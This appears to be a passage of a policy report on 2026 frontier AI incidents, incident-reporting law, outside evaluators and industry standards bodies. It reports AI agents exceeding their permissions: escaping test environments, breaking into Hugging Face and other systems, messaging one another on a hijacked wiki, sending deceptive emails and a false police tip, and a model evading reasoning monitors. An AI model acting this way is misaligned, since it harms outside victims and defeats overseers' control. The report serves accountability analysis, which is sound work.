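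California then turned to much older laws against unfair and fraudulent business practices. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it under these laws on 16 November. His office alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on this. The office also complained that it did not know how many similar incidents there had been because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions.

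A company can therefore be sued over an incident that the reporting law does not cover. The lawsuit may eventually reveal more than an incident form would have, since the form requires little more than a short statement. But the lawsuit began four months after the break-in, and a company preparing its defence has good reason to be careful about what it volunteers.

### What notifying the EU set in motion

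The Commission had heard about the break-in by 21 July but could not yet enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August, and the AI Office first used them on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office sent developers binding requests about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release.

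On 6 November, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission was asking because it had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

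The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

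GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that OpenAI's notice did not oblige anyone to investigate independently or to share the lessons with other developers. More than three months passed before the AI Office sent its specific questions. The notice did give officials a basis for those questions. Unlike California's emergency office, the Commission can also fine a company, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

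It is less clear whether the Act covers the break-in. The duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI never released the model that did most of the hacking, but it did release GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Bloomberg's sources acknowledge that the Act has exemptions for research, but say the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

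Another OpenAI incident shows how uncertain the reporting duty is in practice. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts there, many of them messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. The company's leaders had known about it for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Next Web. OpenAI filed a formal incident report with the EU, but the Commission would not say when. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and outsiders need the filing date to tell whether OpenAI complied.

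In the other case, the "RubyGems" security incident, OpenAI filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* attributes this to a Commission spokesperson, who said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv presents the missing report as a breach of the rules, but also says that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. OpenAI may have broken the law in this case, but it is equally possible that it did not need to file the report on the wiki.

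### The other incidents and their delays

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins by its models. Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. An OpenAI agent got into the Medicare portal of Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance payments. An Anthropic model submitted the 20 incomplete visa applications, and another sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

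The table lists the dates that companies, officials and journalists have given for these events. A dash means that none of them gave a date. The table omits Meta's incidents because the only date Mission Local and TechRadar give for them is the period in which Meta made them public.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company detected it | When it told those affected | When it became public | Delay |
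|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, by the victim; 21 July, by OpenAI | 7 to 9 days until notice |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Spring, for two months | Weeks before OpenAI confirmed it | – | Early September | At least three months from its start to OpenAI's confirmation |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | – | – | 84 days after the event | – | 84 days until notice |
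| First three break-ins (Anthropic) | Before the company's July search | July | – | 30 July | – |
| Three companies (Google) | May | – | – | By October | About four months until Google confirmed it |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | – | – | October | At least four months for the May forms and one month for the August forms |
| Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | Late September | Early October | October | 72 days until detection; at least 75 until notice |

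The figure of 72 days comes from TechRadar's opinion piece, which attributes it to Anthropic. Counting 72 days from 18 July gives 28 September, which matches Hoefer's dating of the detection to late September. The police department complained of a delay of about two months, which is slightly too short.

The 84-day figure for the Medicare portal is harder to confirm because the TechRadar article gives neither the date of the breach nor the date OpenAI told Australia. The figure also does not separate the time OpenAI was unaware of the incident from the time it spent deciding what to do. The same is true of Google's four months.

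These delays can leave victims without evidence to examine. According to TechRadar, many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. If Services Australia followed that practice, it would have had six days left to save the evidence when OpenAI's notice arrived. The companies whose systems Google's model entered in May might have had no logs left.

### The events set against the rules

Only California's and the EU's reporting rules for frontier developers applied in the spring and summer of 2026. The last column of this table shows how the federal practices of October would have classified the same events.

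| Incident | Reportable in California? | Reportable in the EU? | Whom did the company tell anyway? | Control incident under the later federal practices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No, according to state officials | Disputed, because the main model was unreleased | Hugging Face, the Commission and law enforcement | Yes |
| German wiki | No | Unclear, because nobody has shown measurable harm | The AI Office, in a formal report | Probably |
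| "RubyGems" | Cannot be judged | Unclear | The AI Office was in contact with OpenAI but received no formal report | Cannot be judged |
| Medicare portal | Probably not, with no known injury | Cannot be judged | Australia | Probably |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | No | Disputed | The Commission | Probably, although the tests told the models to hack |
| Meta's and Google's breaches | Probably not, with no known injury | Cannot be judged | – | Probably |
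| Visa forms | Probably not | Probably not | The US government | Probably |
| Philadelphia tip | Probably not | Probably not | The police department | Probably |

The California column contains no clear "yes", so the law had little bearing on whether companies disclosed these events or kept quiet. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. With so few reportable events, an office that receives no reports cannot tell a compliant company from one that ignores the rules.

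The voluntary federal practices would have covered nearly everything in the table, but they came out on 16 October, after all of these events. Earlier that month, the White House's Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, this came after Anthropic's disclosure of the visa forms, and the force had not yet designed a way to report incidents. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in effect, but they would not have changed the second column much because both use California's definition of an incident.

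Many entries in the EU column are uncertain for a different reason. Officials still have to decide whether the EU's broader definition covers models in testing and events with no obvious damage. The expected proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic may settle part of this.

### Old incidents that came to light after a rival's disclosure

In the week of OpenAI's announcement, KQED counted only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed a containment failure. In Anthropic's case, a researcher had challenged a model to escape. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed the break-ins it had found by searching old test records. Meta had made its own disclosure by September, and by October Google had disclosed an incident from May.

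Models had improved quickly, which could explain why several companies had similar incidents at about the same time. It explains less well why they found old incidents in the same few months, since Anthropic, for example, already had the transcripts it searched in July. More likely, staff at the other companies saw what had happened to OpenAI and checked their own records for the same thing, though the order of the disclosures does not prove that one led to the next.

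OpenAI's experience supports this. It reviewed its earlier tests only after Hugging Face's announcement and the July alert. A week after its first post, it reported that the agents had also used four accounts on other services, plus a few more in unrelated tests. If Hugging Face had not caught the intruders, OpenAI might have treated the 19 July alert as another internal problem, as it had the alerts of June and early July.

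No deadline in the reporting laws would have prompted these searches. California's 15-day deadline starts running when a company discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't search its records has nothing to report. Illinois's deadline, which will run from a "reasonable belief", might start earlier for a company that ignores an alert, but it would not start for an incident that nobody suspects. A warning shared between companies can prompt a search because staff then know what to look for. In this case, the other companies got the warning from the news.

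### One contractor in two companies' cases

Irregular runs security tests on AI models for their developers. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic traced its first three break-ins to a faulty configuration at Irregular, which gave Claude real internet access in an environment that was supposed to be simulated. TechRadar describes the cause as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which spreads the responsibility more evenly. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI described certain incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face case.

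The public details are too limited to show whether the two companies' cases had the same cause. If they did, two entries in an incident register would reflect a single faulty test setup and would not be independent evidence about the two companies' models. Even if the causes were different, a mistake by a supplier that works for several frontier developers can affect all of them.

The reporting rules handle contractors' mistakes badly because the state laws and the EU Code place their duties on the developer. California or the AI Office would learn of such a mistake only through a client, and only if the result met the definition of an incident. Anthropic's rivals might have most needed to know about the faulty configuration, but no rule required anyone to tell them. The October practices are better because they cover organisations that test agents as well as those that train them. Under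 them, a contractor such as Irregular would be expected to keep records and report incidents itself, though it could decline.

A contractor that runs similar tests on several companies' models may notice a pattern before any of its clients does, but its contracts probably stop it from telling one client about another's incident. A developer that learned of a fault in a shared test environment would have to admit its own incident to warn other developers.

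### Did disclosure work without compulsion?

The incidents can also be read more favourably, because almost none of the companies' disclosures were compulsory. OpenAI published its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, well within California's 15-day limit. It told the Commission before it told the public, let outside researchers read the agents' raw reasoning, and published a report that embarrassed it. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins and itself reported the visa forms to the government, although no application went through. A TechRadar article counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four companies disclosed between July and October. A strict law might have produced less information, if lawyers had limited each account to the facts a form requires.

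OpenAI announced its role quickly, but it probably could not have kept that role secret for long. Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was investigating it. By the time the two companies compared findings on 20 July, Hugging Face's evidence included the address of one of OpenAI's internal systems. The case therefore does not show whether OpenAI would disclose its role in an incident if it could keep it secret.

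The German wiki incident is a better test of that. OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks but confirmed it only after outside researchers had found it and journalists had begun reporting on it. The company then agreed that the industry needed standards for reporting such events and promised its own disclosure framework. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has limits and that legislators should expand existing laws so that the public hears of the next incident, whichever company it comes from.

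Anthropic's record is the best evidence for the favourable reading. Its staff found the visa applications and the false tip themselves, and the company told the authorities concerned. But by then journalists, legislators and prosecutors were asking AI companies about runaway agents, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its behaviour in October does not show that a company would be as open without outside scrutiny.

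There is also no way to know what share of incidents the companies have disclosed. A TechRadar article puts the real number of documented cases above 80, but this is the writer's own tally. The public knows only about cases that a company, a victim or a researcher has revealed. Virkkunen said that companies do not always know what their agents are doing, which suggests that nobody knows about some cases.

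Compulsory reporting would have shortened only some of the delays. Anthropic took 72 days to notice what its model had done in the case of the Philadelphia tip and a few more to tell the police, so a 72-hour reporting rule would have saved a few days at most. OpenAI was late to recognize its connection to the Hugging Face attack because staff had misjudged earlier alerts and the best monitors were not running. A duty to monitor tests, such as the one OpenAI has proposed for California, would address those failures more directly. A reporting deadline would have mattered most for the German wiki, where the company already knew about the incident.

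## Who checks the companies from outside, and with what access?

Most outside evaluators need a company's permission to examine its models or safety work. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which has had the legal power to demand access since August 2026.

An evaluator's findings depend on what the company lets it see. Most evaluators use an API, which lets them send requests to the model and read its answers. This shows what the model can do, but not how it behaved during training or internal use. To learn that, they need internal records and conversations with staff.

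The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes evaluators who apply their own methods from those who check how a developer did its assessment and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. The first group may need access only to the model, while the second also needs the company's evidence.

### Government institutes

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 and funds it. AISI often tests models before release, but no British law requires companies to submit them. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic bypassed the institute for the first time in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported a second case later that month.

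The companies may not have been entirely free to choose. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release. The administration had dropped the request by 11 October. If the request explains Anthropic's decisions, Britain lost its early access because the US government asked for models to be withheld.

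The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now called CAISSI), part of the standards institute NIST. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that it signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and its staff can test them in classified settings.

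The centre still lacked permanent legal standing in May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its leadership is also vulnerable to political pressure. Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as director after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post.

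### Non-profits and contractors

METR is the non-profit with the widest access. Most of its money comes from donors. It does not accept funding from AI companies or donations from frontier companies' employees, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. The UK's AISI is among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from advising the EU's AI Office. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months.

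Financial independence did not give METR full control over what it published. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR (2026) therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

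In its published review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of a staff survey, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

For a broader study in early 2026, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. A reader's comment under the report points to a footnote acknowledging that companies could leave the process silently at any time. The report therefore describes the industry as a whole but does not help readers identify the least careful company.

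Other non-profits specialise more narrowly. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their developers. Redwood Research studies how to keep control of models that might be misaligned. In October, one employee from Redwood and one from METR published the results of three weeks of trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitors. They found several new weaknesses. AVERI, an auditing organisation, examined Google DeepMind without pay. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts free use of the companies' models.

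Commercial contractors include Irregular and Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Some have government backing. In 2025 Scale AI announced in *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* that developers could use Scale to run tests it was designing with the US institute. This saves officials from building every test themselves, but developers could choose whether to share the results with the government, so they could keep a bad result private.

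| Evaluator | Legal basis | Who pays | Usual access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Part of the British government; companies take part voluntarily | British taxpayers | Models before release, sometimes without safeguards | AISI for its own reports; the company for its system card |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Voluntary agreements with companies | US taxpayers | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | Depends on each agreement and on what the government classifies |
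| EU AI Office | The AI Act | EU budget | Documents and, if necessary, the model itself | The Commission, subject to confidentiality rules |
| METR and other non-profits | Agreement with each company | Mostly donors in METR's case | Days or weeks with a model; sometimes internal records | Varies from company approval to limited redactions |
| Commercial contractors | Contract | Usually the company under test | Whatever the contract allows | Usually the company |

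### Two outside tests of one model

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and AISI both described their tests of it in early December.

| | SecureBio | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Help with biological misuse, and safeguards against it | Ability to break into a simulated company network |
| Time | 18 days from first access to final report | 12 attempts, with a median of about 15 hours each |
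| Versions | One with outer filters off, one with no biological safeguards, and others with full safeguards | Without the safeguards against cyberattacks that public versions have |
| Main finding | A weakness in the model's own refusals, which OpenAI fixed | The model succeeded in every attempt |

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how outside testers with early access can help a company make a model safer. SecureBio received the model on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused to help with evading the screening meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness would have mattered mainly if someone had got past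 the filters.

AISI spent five months building its test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and did not expect any model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time AISI used the test. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network had no human defenders, so the result does not show that the model could defeat a well-staffed company. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

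The two evaluators did different work, but both covered subjects that OpenAI had tested itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biology and cybersecurity. This overlap is useful because an outsider may catch something the company missed. Repeating a test on successive models also helps. SecureBio recognised the missing refusals as a change because earlier models had behaved differently. AISI could see how quickly hacking ability was improving because GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt at Zero Energy.

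Neither of the two December reports covers AI self-improvement, although GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released at its High level for that risk. They also don't examine OpenAI's findings, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that this model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), by contrast, includes alignment tests of the earlier model by AISI and Apollo, and a separate AISI evaluation of how well people can monitor it.

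METR had API access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, for ten business days. METR used five tasks to study whether the model would greatly speed up AI research, but did not assess the model's alignment. It drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names a second outside evaluator, Frontier Design.

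Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that external testing "produced findings consistent with" the company's judgement that the model had not doubled the pace of development. But METR (2026) wrote that it had not set out to verify claims about any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, but a hurried reader of the system card might think an outside tester had checked the threshold. METR's report and the two December reports also cover different dangers, so readers could not use them to compare the companies' models.

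### The American pre-release review

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers of the most capable models to give the US government early access. Industry objections had delayed the signing by about two weeks. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of access before release, but the final order allows up to 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also encourages companies to give some critical infrastructure operators limited early access.

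Officials had 60 days to write a framework for the reviews. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of tests that the government may classify. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval before release.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework for testing AI models (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It briefed companies the next day but did not publish the text. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished.

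Some of the framework's contents have leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a review by officials from several agencies. The review reportedly covers closed models, which only the developer can distribute, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the framework did not clearly define either condition. Companies were to submit models that were almost ready for launch, so earlier versions used internally would fall outside the review.

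A reported restriction on access during the review might partly address the danger of internal use. The model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean that the company's own staff might have to limit their use of the model while the government examined it. If so, a review could delay internal work as well as public release.

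Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish why the administration kept the framework private. National security is one possible reason. If officials published the tests, developers could train models to pass them, and foreign governments would learn which risks worried US officials. This is a good argument for hiding the test questions but a weaker one for hiding which companies are covered, who reviews their models and what happens afterwards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

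Smaller developers had more practical complaints. Semafor pointed out that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join before seeing the rules. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did not know whether they could submit a model. Being left out would spare them the delay, but customers might prefer a closed rival that could advertise a government review. Excluding open-weight models would also leave out the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

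The review may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. In June, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market temporarily, then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security. A developer considering a refusal would know about this. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public.

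### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By mid-October, at least one group of evaluators had started work at Anthropic.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

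METR can publish findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them in public without revealing the redacted material. This is a large change from METR's agreement with OpenAI in June. The terms were also the result of bargaining. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that both companies initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

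Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio started here, with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report.
- The middle tier provides more information and allows evaluators to publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
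- The highest tier adds access close to an employee's. METR was the only evaluator in it in October.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of established practice. He thought six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Unlike Anthropic, a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

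OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

- Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample versions of the model and read training and monitoring records.
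- Transluce, which studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, whose researchers study what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If employees tell Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

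These agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's Slack messages, and the company limits whom they can talk to. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. Three recently fired OpenAI safety researchers, who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, called the agreements a retreat from the pledge. OpenAI calls this a first phase and has discussed a longer project with Transluce for early 2027, so it could still widen access.

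At Anthropic, the non-profit METR can follow a problem from one team to another and publish without approval, while at OpenAI it examines one training run. If METR reports more problems at Anthropic, this may only be because it could see more there.

### What the law can compel

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. If these are not enough, or if the AI Office suspects a serious risk, the Office can evaluate the model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to help. The Commission can require access through an API, source code or other means. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability on the European market, or withdraw the model.

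The Commission's only known steps so far are requests for information. It has not announced any evaluation in which it compelled a company to give access to a model. It is also unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models, and the models that most need inspection may be those a company uses only internally.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice have a duty to use qualified independent evaluators to test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company has searched and found nobody suitable. The company selects the evaluator, so the Code doesn't give any particular outsider a right to test.

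The US state of Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor with a legal mandate would not have to negotiate access every year. The audits will be most useful if auditors can see internal records and test whether safeguards work. If auditors only compare a company's documents with each other, a company with a vague safety framework will pass easily.

California has chosen a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help companies find an auditor and make it harder for unqualified firms to sell audits, but it does not by itself require companies to let auditors in. SB 53 also requires companies only to describe their use of outside assessors, not to admit one.

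### Money, access and independence

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises the usual concern about evaluators' financial ties to AI companies. Anthropic named the consulting firm as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work, and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture had already formed a joint business group in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would find hard to meet.

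An evaluator that refuses company money avoids this conflict, but if it depends on a company for access, it may soften a report so that the company invites it back. METR's reports still contain plenty of criticism, but its reluctance to invite comparisons between companies shows that even a donor-funded evaluator may hold back information the public would want.

Government institutes depend less on any one company, but a government can have its own reasons to restrict testing, as the American request about AISI showed. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has suggested that the industry pay for audits through a common fund, which would make an auditor's income depend less on a particular client. The fund would also need a way to assign auditors, since companies that could still choose their own would probably prefer lenient ones.

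Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. AISI had a more serious problem in July. During its hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. It has since begun building new network controls and live monitoring for its tests.

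## What can the industry's joint bodies and pledges do?

Frontier developers can share information and agree on standards without a new law. But no joint body can yet inspect a company against its will or make it stop work, and the pledges companies jointly backed in late 2026 carry no penalties.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The founders wanted "one vehicle" for discussing and acting on AI safety across companies, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*. The Decoder's *AI safety gets a push from Chris Meserole* describes the forum's early steps, including a first director, a $10 million safety fund and a paper on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

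In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them and worrying new capabilities. Sharing this privately has an advantage over publication, because a company can describe a weakness before fixing it. But regulators, outside researchers and developers that don't belong to the Forum learn nothing from it.

Such a channel could have been useful in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's staff noticed in late May 2026 that agents in training had reached the internet, and a warning to other members then could have led them to check their own tests two months earlier than they did. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sent one, but Anthropic searched its old transcripts only after OpenAI had gone public, which suggests that no useful warning reached it earlier.

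### A shared scale for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Many companies and evaluators have their own systems for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The Forum has drafted a common one, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which for now covers only help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for software flaws. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft in the meantime.

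Raters score a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four dimensions. The first two measure severity and the other two measure likelihood.

| Dimension | What a score of 0 means | What a score of 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools already offer | The model is about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards |
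| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one specific action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can use it with little effort to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

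The scores combine into a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other three scores can move the rating. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone knock a website offline. Criminals already sell that service, so the gain would be zero however easy the jailbreak was to use. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a zero may still be harmful, but that ordinary measures such as a platform's usage policies should deal with it.

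Suppose a tester finds one jailbreak that works on two companies' models. Today, one company might rate it "moderate" and the other "priority two", and outsiders could not tell whether the companies disagreed. With a shared scale, the tester could send both companies the same four scores, and each would know how urgently the other should be working on a fix. A government could also require companies to report every jailbreak above a certain rating, without receiving reports of minor ones.

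The scores would be harder to compare over time because they depend on what attackers can already do with other tools. If a jailbreak gives attackers an advantage in January, and by June a free model without safeguards can do the same work, the jailbreak's capability gain falls to zero even though nobody has fixed it. A drop in the average rating could mean that safeguards improved or that dangerous tools became easier to get. Companies would also have a reason to give their own flaws low scores, so the scale would be more useful if outsiders could check the ratings.

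Tom's Hardware describes the draft as strikingly similar to a system Anthropic proposed in July 2026, but could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to it. It would be fairly ordinary for an industry to adopt one member's method as its standard.

The framework rates what people can make a model do, so it would not apply to most of the 2026 incidents, in which agents acted without instructions. OpenAI itself had switched off some safeguards on the models that attacked Hugging Face, so the attack involved no jailbreak. Incidents like these need a separate severity scale, which the US agencies have so far only listed as future work.

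### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a body that does more than the Forum. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He said its funding would need to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", to pay for skilled staff and the computing power for large tests, according to The Straits Times. The three companies were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and audits, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

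Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists three functions from press reports: setting standards for tests before release, setting standards for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors.

If OpenAI and Google ran the same hacking test under the same conditions, customers and officials could compare the results. A common definition of an incident would let researchers add up the companies' figures. Certifying auditors would give some assurance that they know how to examine an AI company, whoever pays for the work.

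The companies had not said how the Authority would enforce its standards. It could name or expel a member that broke the rules, but an expelled developer could keep training and selling models. The companies based their plan on FINRA, which regulates US brokers and has more power over its members because federal law requires most brokers to join. The Authority would lack that power unless a government, or perhaps large customers and insurers, made membership a condition of doing business.

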